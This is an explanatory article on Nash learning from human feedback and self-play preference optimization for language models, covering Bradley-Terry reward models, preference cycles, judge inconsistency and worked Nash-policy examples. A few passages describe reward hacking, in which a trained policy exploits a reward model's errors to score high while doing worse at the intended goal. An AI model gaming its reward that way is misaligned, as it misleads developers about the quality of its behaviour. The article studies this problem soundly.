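# Nash learning from human feedback and self-play preference optimization as alignment methods

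## Training on human preferences, and the game-theoretic alternative

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) and self-play preference optimization are methods for training large language models on comparisons between answers. They aim for a model whose answers people, or an automated stand-in for people, would prefer at least half the time over those of any competing model. "Nash" refers to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Most earlier methods convert the comparisons into a numerical score for each answer and train the model to score high. Researchers proposed the newer methods in 2023 and 2024, arguing that a single score cannot represent everything in human comparisons.

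### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of human writing, which contains many errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A useful model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Developers therefore train the model further, usually first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and then on preferences.

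Preference training uses comparisons as data. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, a labeller marks the better one, and the developers store the prompt with the preferred and rejected answers. Much of the appeal is that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer. The approach grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The term reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later, and ChatGPT is the best-known application of the method.

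A comparison records which answer won, but not by how much, and another labeller might have chosen differently. To get from such records to a quantity that a model can maximize, developers need an assumption about how the comparisons arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of $y$ beating another answer $y'$ is

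$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $\succ$ stands for "beats" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Only the difference between the two scores matters: equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

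This assumption is stronger than it may look. Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%. Each win rate corresponds to a one-point lead in score, so A leads C by two points, and the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, whatever labellers actually prefer. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains, an answer that wins more than half the time against another must also have the higher score. Because scores put answers in order, they cannot reproduce a preference cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

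Developers estimate the hidden scores with a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and one answer and outputs one number. They often start from the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that produces the number. They then adjust the network until the recorded comparisons are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which means minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

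where $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison, $y_l$ the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data.

The next step trains the language model itself. In this context researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi$, and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that solves

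$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the new policy's answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely produce.

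The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those in its training data. It may give high scores to bad answers that are unlike them, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such answers. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy earns high reward but does worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy producing varied answers instead of collapsing onto a single high-scoring one.

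How much variety remains in the model's answers depends on $\beta$. The objective's exact solution is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and the first scores half a point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, about 62% of labellers prefer the first. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the ideal policy favours it by $e^5$ to 1, or roughly 148 to 1, so between these two answers the model almost always gives the one that only a modest majority of labellers prefer.

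Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It inverts the exact solution to express an answer's reward in terms of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and under the reference policy, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) count it among the methods that maximize a reward in *Direct Nash Optimization*.

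### From a reward to a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward model, which scores individual answers, with a preference model. The team, at Google DeepMind, first released the work in December 2023. A preference model takes a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and outputs $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, which one can read as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Developers can start with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then refine it on human comparisons.

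The only structural requirement is antisymmetry: $P(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x)$. If the first answer has a 70% chance of winning, the second has a 30% chance, and an answer compared with itself has a 50% chance. The probabilities for different pairs don't have to be related in the way the Bradley-Terry formula requires, so preferences that follow the formula are a special case.

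This freedom makes "the best answer" harder to define. A reward model ranks all answers, but a preference model only compares them in pairs, and an answer that does well against one opponent may do badly against another. One solution is to fix the opponent. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy to win as often as possible against a fixed distribution of answers. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, point out that such a policy is not guaranteed to do well against opponents stronger than the one it trained against.

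Munos and colleagues instead let the opponent vary. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that an answer from policy $\pi$ beats an answer from policy $\pi'$, averaged over prompts and over the answers of both. The objective is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The inner part of the formula finds, for each candidate policy $\pi$, the rival $\pi'$ against which it does worst. The outer part selects the candidate whose worst result is best. This is a game between two players who each pick a policy. The first player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison and the second player's is the remainder, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players have the same options and rules, so the safest policy for one is also the safest for the other, and they end up with the same policy. That shared policy is the Nash policy, which no rival beats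 more than half the time.

In practice the objective also includes the KL penalty, for the same reason as in RLHF: the preference model is likely to be more accurate on answers that the reference policy tends to give. The payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ plays the part that $\beta$ plays in RLHF. Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy, and the opponent collects the payment. The equilibrium of this second game is the regularized Nash policy. It need not be the same as the Nash policy of the game without the penalty, and a policy that is unbeatable once the penalty counts can still lose more than half of the plain comparisons to some rival.

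The game-theoretic approach changes what "aligned" means. In RLHF, the aligned policy maximizes a hidden score that people are assumed to assign to answers. In the game, Cai and colleagues describe alignment as "non-domination under the induced preference relation", meaning that no other policy does systematically better in head-to-head comparison. This definition needs no hidden score, but it depends on the judge and on the set of policies the players may choose from.

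### Where the idea came from

The problem of learning from preferences is older than large language models. A web search company may have no reliable way to grade a single ranking of documents for a query, but it can show users a mixture of two rankings and observe which one they respond to. In 2009 Yue and colleagues formalized this as the dueling bandits problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best action from the results.

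Most early work on dueling bandits assumed that one action, called a Condorcet winner, beats every other. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) considered this assumption too strong. They observed that a population's preferences can be cyclic even when each individual's are not, and that problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in practice. They instead let the learner choose at random among actions. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw loses to another, but a player who chooses each with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Dudík and colleagues called a mixture that beats or ties every alternative a von Neumann winner, after the mathematician whose minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. They extended the idea from single actions to policies, which choose an action based on context, as a language model chooses an answer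 based on the prompt.

The same object appeared earlier in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its names there include minimax winner and maximal lottery.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, brought the von Neumann winner into the theory of RLHF and proved that, for arbitrary preferences, one can find it with methods for several players who learn from ordinary rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues say they were the first to consider this learning problem, but Wang and colleagues point to a 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues that, on their reading, had already pursued the same goal with an algorithm too slow for general use.

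Several groups turned the idea into training methods within about eight months of the Google DeepMind paper of December 2023. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Research, showed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one policy playing against itself can replace two competing policies. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, not on language models. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research followed in April 2024 with a method for language models. In May, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in a collaboration led from the University of California, Los Angeles, released *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. A team at Tencent AI Lab added *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) in July. The Swamy and Wu teams both called their method self-play preference optimization, but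 the first is abbreviated SPO and the second SPPO.

Self-play here means comparing the policy's answers with its own current or earlier answers. In the simplest version, the policy produces several answers to a prompt, a judge compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. Despite the phrase "human feedback", the judge is often a model. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4, and Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters.

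### The claims and what they depend on

The papers of 2023 and 2024 make four main claims for the approach. First, a preference model can represent cyclic preferences, which no reward model can do. Second, the Nash policy respects diverse preferences, since it can spread its probability over answers that different groups favour, whereas a reward-maximizing policy would settle on one. Third, a preference model depends less than a reward model on the distribution of answers in its training data, because it compares two given answers instead of scoring one against an implicit background of others. Fourth, Munos and colleagues write that optimizing preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", and Rosset and colleagues make a related point, warning that a fixed reward function becomes outdated as the policy changes.

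These claims imply that the methods produce better-aligned models only if several further premises hold. Cycles, or other patterns that no score can fit, must occur often enough in real comparisons to matter. Where they do occur, a policy that no rival beats must be a good response to them, and one that is acceptable to people who disagree with the majority. Training must also come close to that policy with a real neural network and a limited number of comparisons. This is not guaranteed, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes the learning theory behind scalable NLHF as limited.

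The claim about reward hacking assumes that a learned preference model is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, although both are neural networks that developers fit to the same kind of data. Even an unexploitable preference model would help only if the comparisons used to train it favoured answers that are good, not just answers that look good to the judge. The published results are evidence for the game-theoretic objective only if the gains came from that objective and not from other parts of the same experiments, such as fresh training data in every round or a more capable judge.

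## Preference cycles: what they are and how often they occur

The argument for a preference model begins with cycles, because no reward model can reproduce one. The literature uses "cycle" for four different things. One person may really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group's majority votes may form a cycle even though each member ranks the options consistently. A language model acting as judge may return cyclic verdicts, perhaps only because it favours whichever answer comes first in the prompt. And a record of choices may contain a cycle by chance, when a few close comparisons happen to fall the wrong way. The distinction matters because a preference model that reproduced a chance cycle would be fitting noise.

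Random variation in labels can produce many cycles even when the underlying preferences contain none. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and A therefore beats C in 69%. If a labeller marks each pair once, the three recorded choices form a cycle 22% of the time. For three equally good answers, the figure is 25%. A raw count of cycles is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many would arise from noise alone.

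### Three consistent raters, one circular majority

Munos and colleagues give a small example of a cycle that comes from pooling raters' preferences. Three raters score three answers, and each prefers whichever of two answers they score higher.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| $y_3$ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Preferences across a group of raters can form a cycle even when each rater's own ranking is consistent. For example, suppose rater 1 ranks three answers $y_3, y_1, y_2$ from best to worst, rater 2 ranks them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and rater 3 ranks them $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Raters 1 and 3 prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, raters 2 and 3 prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and raters 1 and 2 prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. A randomly chosen rater has each of these preferences with probability 2/3, and together they form a cycle. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet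 paradox.

No set of scores can fit this circle, since $r(y_1)$ would have to be higher than itself. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another one does not help, because the contradiction depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives the three answers equal scores. The reward model then predicts a 50% win rate where the actual rate is 67%, and the equal scores provide no training signal for changing the proportions in which the reference policy gives the three answers.

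Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved the general version in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Leaving ties aside, some reward function orders a set of answers as the majority does if and only if the set contains no cycle. It is enough to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle contains one. For example, A might beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. If C also beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D form one.

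Cycles between whole models are weaker evidence of cyclic preferences than cycles between answers, because models on a leaderboard can form a cycle even when a single score ranks every answer. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the answers are numbers and everyone prefers the higher one. One policy chooses at random among 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings.

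### Cycles within one person

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether individuals have circular preferences. In 1969 Amos Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to inconsistency, and had them choose between five gambles, presented two at a time, in which bigger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Each participant faced each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with decoy questions in between. Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it in most of the trials, and by this standard some participants' preferences were circular.

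Tversky's finding became famous, but its statistics are disputed. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) recounts that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found only one of the violations of transitivity statistically significant. In 2005, Myung and colleagues used Bayesian methods and sided with Tversky.

Regenwetter and colleagues object to the majority standard itself. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She explains that she picks the place closest to where she taught that day, and that she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her preferences on each teaching day correspond to those of one of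 the three raters in the earlier example.

Their own test is whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, with the ranking free to change from one choice to the next. Any such mixture must satisfy

$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1$$

for every three options. If each preference in a circle has the same probability $p$, this becomes $p + p - (1-p) \le 1$, so $p$ can be at most 2/3. The adviser and the three raters sit exactly at this limit. A circle in which every majority exceeds two-thirds cannot come from consistent people, however one mixes them.

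Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices across three sets of gambles: updated versions of Tversky's, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles with prizes other than cash. One student broke the inequality significantly, in two of the three sets. Simulations suggested that the test would detect about 77% of randomly chosen departures from the mixture model. That student's choices in the two sets contained 29 and 46 circular triples, while the other 52 combinations of student and set contained between 0 and 55, so counting circular triples alone would have been misleading.

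The test assumes that each choice is a fresh random draw from the mixture. Birnbaum's published comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), contrasts the test with a different approach. Later evidence is mixed. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) lists several failed attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern, but Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a review of six replications in which many individuals predictably violated the majority standard.

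Response times offer another way to separate preference from noise. People usually decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so a cycle that comes from noise should contain at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked two existing datasets for this. In one, participants violated the majority standard along 21% of potential cycles, and in 54% of those cases every choice was faster than the participant's median. In the other, the figures were 15% and 90%. This check would not rule out someone like the adviser, who could decide quickly every day. The full method is stricter, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that no mixture of consistent preferences, with or without noise, can explain the violations it identifies. Typically, these cycles arise because people accept a series of small cuts in the prize for small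 gains in the chance of winning, then give up a large part of that chance to get the large prize back.

Some individuals therefore seem likely to have genuinely cyclic preferences. However, the experiments used gambles, which researchers often chose to provoke cycles. A reader who trades accuracy against brevity might behave similarly, but the percentages do not carry over to language-model answers.

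### How likely a pool of labellers is to produce a cycle

Liu and colleagues give a theorem on how likely pooling is to produce a cycle. It concerns $m \ge 3$ labellers and $n \ge 3$ answers to one prompt. Each labeller independently draws a complete ranking, without ties, from the Luce model, in which every answer $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An answer takes first place with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. One of the remaining answers then takes second place by the same rule, and so on down the list. All weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, and the majority of the $m$ labellers decides each comparison. Under these assumptions,

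$$\Pr(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where the positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the number of labellers and the bounds. As the answers multiply, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences.

Suppose three labellers rank the answers independently, with all rankings equally likely. Three given answers form a cycle only if the labellers hold the three rotations of one ranking, as in the three-rater example. That happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so one expects six or seven cycles among them. A larger set will almost surely contain a cycle somewhere, but the expected share of triples that form cycles stays at 5.6%. Liu and colleagues report a similar figure for three answers, about 6%, when they draw the population shares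 of the six possible rankings at random.

A more serious difficulty is that cycles in the Luce model arise only because the panel of labellers is a small sample of the population. The chance that a labeller ranks $i$ above $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, because the other answers do not affect which of the two comes first. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r = \log \lambda$, so a reward model can describe the whole population perfectly.

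Suppose three answers have weights 4, 2 and 1. In the population, the first beats the second 67% of the time, the second beats the third 67% of the time, and the first beats the third 80% of the time. A panel of three labellers still produces a circular majority in about 2.5% of cases, and that chance falls towards zero as the panel grows. The theorem shows that a reward model will miss something if "human preferences" means the votes of one small panel. NLHF instead uses the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another, and under that definition the theorem's cycles are sampling noise.

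Real labellers probably do not meet these assumptions. They may find two answers equally good. The bounds on the weights also exclude a set that mixes sensible answers with ever worse gibberish, though they may suit samples from one competent model. Most importantly, the Luce model uses one set of weights for everybody and treats disagreement as random, whereas real people differ in lasting ways, for example in how much detail they want. Lasting differences can create a cycle that no amount of data removes, as they would if each of the three raters represented a third of the population. Other patterns of difference rule cycles out. If people differ only in their ideal length for an answer, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to that ideal, a classic result of social choice theory guarantees that majority preferences contain no cycles.

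There is little direct evidence on which pattern prevails among people who compare language-model answers. Much of the data cannot show cycles, because a cycle needs three answers to the same prompt and many records hold only two. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. For three answers to one prompt, it might decide one pair by honesty and the next by helpfulness, and it kept the triples in which the winners formed a cycle. The resulting four datasets, of 216 to 363 instances each, can test whether a model can represent cycles, but they don't measure how often people produce cycles when they judge which answer is better overall. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looked for cycles in UltraFeedback and another public dataset, HelpSteer2, but used LLaMA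 3 models rather than people as the evaluators.

### Cycles in model judges

Researchers have measured how often model judges' preferences form cycles. These measurements matter for training as well as evaluation, because when a model supplies the comparisons, its cycles become part of the game whether or not people have the same cycles.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges to compare different models' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. The study averaged the judge's stated probabilities across the two orders and counted anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. The broad measure includes any three results that do not fit a ranking with ties, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Without the tie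 band, the measure counts only cycles. The table gives the share of instructions that failed each test, for three models far apart in quality and for three that were close.

| Judge | Models compared | Broad measure | No tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | close | 8.45% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | far apart | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | close | 20.87% | 1.99% |

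Most of the non-transitivity in the headline figures therefore involves ties. The weaker judge looks much worse on the broad measure because it tends to favour responses based on the order in which they are shown. Reversing the order changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the two orders brings many of its preference probabilities close to 50%, which the researchers count as ties.

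Position bias is also closely associated with GPT-4-Turbo's failures. For the three close models, its verdicts all stayed the same when the order of the answers changed on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions showed non-transitivity. The other 588 instructions accounted for 67 of the 68 non-transitive cases. Order may not have caused all 67, because a judge is most open to its influence when two answers are about equally good, and near-equal answers also produce cycles by chance. When Xu and colleagues had the judge reason step by step before choosing, the number of instructions with stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but the number of non-transitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153. They conclude that the judge's own criteria contribute alongside position bias.

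The cycles largely disappeared in overall win rates. Across 20 models, the researchers found none when they averaged results over both presentation orders, and one when they used a single random order for each comparison. To make the rankings more stable, they compared every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This raised one measure of rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which is based on people's votes, from 82.1% to 86.3%.

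Other researchers treat judges' cycles as a defect in the data. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a way to reduce such inconsistencies in evaluators' training data. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and infers that most cycles are noise. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a task that rewards a clean ranking will favour data that contain one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests instead that a model may hold several coherent orderings and use different ones at different times. The judge would then resemble the adviser with her three classrooms, and its cycles would reflect a mixture of criteria that developers might want to separate before training on them.

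### How a reward model can fail without a cycle

The Bradley-Terry formula can be wrong even when preferences are transitive. Munos and colleagues cite an example by Bertrand and colleagues (2023) in which Elo scores, the chess ratings based on the same formula, give the wrong order even though there is no cycle.

In a simple example, answer A is formal, answer B is informal, and answer C is a copy of B with an obvious mistake. People are split on style, so A beats B in 55% of comparisons. A beats C in 60%, since few people change their style preference because of the mistake. But B beats C in 95%, because almost everyone notices the mistake when the two answers are otherwise the same. There is no cycle, since A beats both other answers and B beats C.

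Munos and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in its training data. If the three answers are equally common in that data, B has the highest average because it beats its own flawed copy so often. The reward model therefore scores B above A and predicts that B will win 59% of their comparisons, although B actually wins 45%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, RLHF's ideal policy then produces B more than 40 times as often as A.

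If C is removed from the data, A comes out ahead. Munos and colleagues also prove, more generally, that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward changes with the distribution of answers used to fit it.

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, so the size of the sum measures the misfit. The sum is about 2.1 in the three-rater example and about 2.7 in this transitive example. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) distinguishes cyclicality from intransitivity. Comparisons can have a cyclic component, which no set of scores can represent, even when the preferences are transitive. Xu and colleagues observed a mild case of this. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus in 68% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo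 would also beat Claude 3 Opus in 68% of comparisons, but the judge preferred it in 72%.

The two objectives can differ even when Bradley-Terry fits the preferences exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the policy can use only some mixtures of answers. The permitted policy with the highest average reward loses to another permitted policy, though only by 50 comparisons to 49. A strong penalty for leaving the reference policy can restrict the policy in this way.

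### When a cycle would matter

Many cycles would make no difference to training. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, three of which form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%. The fourth beats each of them, so a policy can give that answer regardless of the cycle. A cycle affects the choice of method only when no answer beats all the others, which is when the Nash policy has to randomize.

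The size of the majorities matters too. If each preference in a cycle has a 51% majority, a policy that always gives one of the three answers loses 51% of comparisons to the answer that beats it, one point more than the Nash policy would. The loss can be larger, but it is limited if each person's own preferences are consistent. In that case, by the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues use, the three majorities add up to at most 200%, so at least one is no larger than two-thirds. The answer that loses that comparison beats the third answer, so a policy that always gives it loses at most two-thirds of comparisons to either of the others.

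The effect of cycles on training therefore depends on how often large ones occur among the best answers a model would actually give. Xu and colleagues found more non-transitivity when GPT-4-Turbo compared models of similar quality, which suggests that cycles could become more common as a policy concentrates on good answers. But closely matched answers also tend to have win rates near 50%, where a cycle does little harm and is hard to distinguish from noise. Measuring how often large cycles occur would require several answers per prompt from a trained model and a large panel of people to compare every pair. Without such data, we know that cycles are possible but not how common they are among these answers. The reversal of A and B may be a better argument for a preference model, since it requires only disagreement over style and a flawed copy of one answer, both of which are easy to find among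 samples from a language model.

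## What the Nash policy guarantees

A preference model can record a cycle, but developers still need a rule for turning its pairwise probabilities into a policy. The Nash policy is one such rule. Leaving aside the KL penalty and taking one prompt at a time, a policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash policy if

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

A rival policy's win rate against $\pi^*$ is an average over the answers it gives, so it can exceed one half only if some single answer's win rate does. Checking $\pi^*$ against each answer is therefore enough to show that no policy beats it more than half the time.

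### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B in 60% of comparisons, B to C in 80%, and C to A in 70%. The table gives the win rate of the answer in each row against the answer in each column.

| | A | B | C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 20% | 50% | 45% |

A policy that always gives A loses to C, one that always gives B loses to A, and one that always gives C loses to B. The Nash policy therefore has to mix them. To find the proportions, note that any policy ties with itself. If a Nash policy won more than half the time against one of the answers it uses, it would have to win less than half against another, which the definition rules out. So it must win exactly half the time against every answer it uses. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three probabilities,

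$$0.5a + 0.4b + 0.7c = 0.5 \;\text{ (against A)}, \qquad 0.6a + 0.5b + 0.2c = 0.5 \;\text{ (against B)}.$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the first equation reduces to $b = 2c$ and the second to $a = 3c$. The Nash policy gives A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. It also ties with C, since $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.333 \times 0.8 + 0.167 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

A Bradley-Terry reward leads to a different choice. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted reward reproduces the average win rates in the last column, so B gets the highest score and A and C tie behind it. The reward model predicts that B will beat A 60% of the time, but B actually wins 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, RLHF's ideal policy gives B about 97% of the time. A policy that always gives A would beat it in 59% of comparisons.

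Even the choice of B depends on which pairs the developer collected. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that when the data lacks one pair in a cycle, the reward can favour any of the three answers, depending on which pair is missing. Without comparisons between C and A, the reward here would favour A, and without comparisons between B and C it would favour C. The Nash policy does not depend on how often each pair appears, provided that the preference model is right about all of them, but the model may be wrong about a pair if it has no data on it.

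The three majorities in the example add up to 210%, more than any population of people with consistent preferences can produce, so this judge must be inconsistent or noisy. The method works the same way for milder cycles.

The other feature is that an answer's share can fall when people prefer it more strongly. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the *other two*. If A beat B 70% of the time instead of 60%, A's share would fall from 50% to 43%, and C's would rise from 17% to 29%. A rival that always gave A would now do better against B, so the policy would need more of C, the answer that beats A. The Nash policy therefore lacks monotonicity, a property voting theorists usually want, which means that extra support for an option never hurts it.

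### Existence, and the guarantee of one half

Swamy and colleagues note that a Nash policy always exists because of the minimax theorem. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee against every opponent. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee $v$, which limits the first player to $1 - v$. By the theorem, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the second player can impose. Hence $v = 1 - v$, so $v$ is one half.

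The theorem requires a set of policies that is closed under mixing. The set of all probability distributions over a finite set of answers meets this condition, but the set of distributions that one neural network can produce may not. For an unrestricted policy, the guarantee also holds on each prompt, because a rival that beat the policy on one prompt and copied it on all the others would beat it overall.

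If one answer is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always gives that answer. Any policy that sometimes gave another answer would lose to the winner overall, because it would tie when it gave the same answer and lose more often than not when it didn't. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the Nash policy always gives the same answer only if that answer is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it must mix at least three answers. If it mixed only two, the better one would beat the mixture more than half the time, and by definition no answer can do that against a Nash policy.

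When the Bradley-Terry model fits, the answer with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy and the reward-maximizing policy agree, provided the KL penalty is negligible and the policy can choose freely among answers. When the model does not fit, the two policies can differ even if the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example with the flawed copy, the Nash policy always gives the formal answer.

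The collapse to one answer also weakens the claim that Nash policies preserve diversity. Without a penalty, the Nash policy always gives the same answer if even 51% of people prefer it to each alternative. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with a population split evenly between two options, where a tiny error in the fitted reward leads RLHF to choose one option almost exclusively. The Nash policy without a penalty is just as sensitive to small errors here. At exactly 50%, every mixture of the two options is a Nash policy, but if the preference model estimates 50.1% for one of them, the only Nash policy is to give that option every time.

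Liu and colleagues argue that Condorcet winners are nevertheless rare, so the Nash policy will usually mix. Under the Luce model from their theorem on cycles, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists among $n$ answers falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labellers, and the rate approaches $1/n$ with more labellers. This remains true if one answer has a much larger weight than the others, as long as the ratio of the weights stays bounded. It also remains true if some labellers have arbitrary rankings, as long as more than half follow the model.

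The objection to the theorem on cycles also applies here, because the mixing comes from the votes of one small panel and would change with a new panel. A Nash policy based on the preferences of a randomly chosen person would always give the answer with the largest weight.

### The same idea in voting theory

Germain Kreweras described the same solution in 1965 as a way for a group to choose by lottery, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. The margin between two options is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that its average margin against any other lottery is at least zero. With 100 voters, the margins in the A/B/C example are 20, 60 and 40, and the maximal lottery gives the same shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

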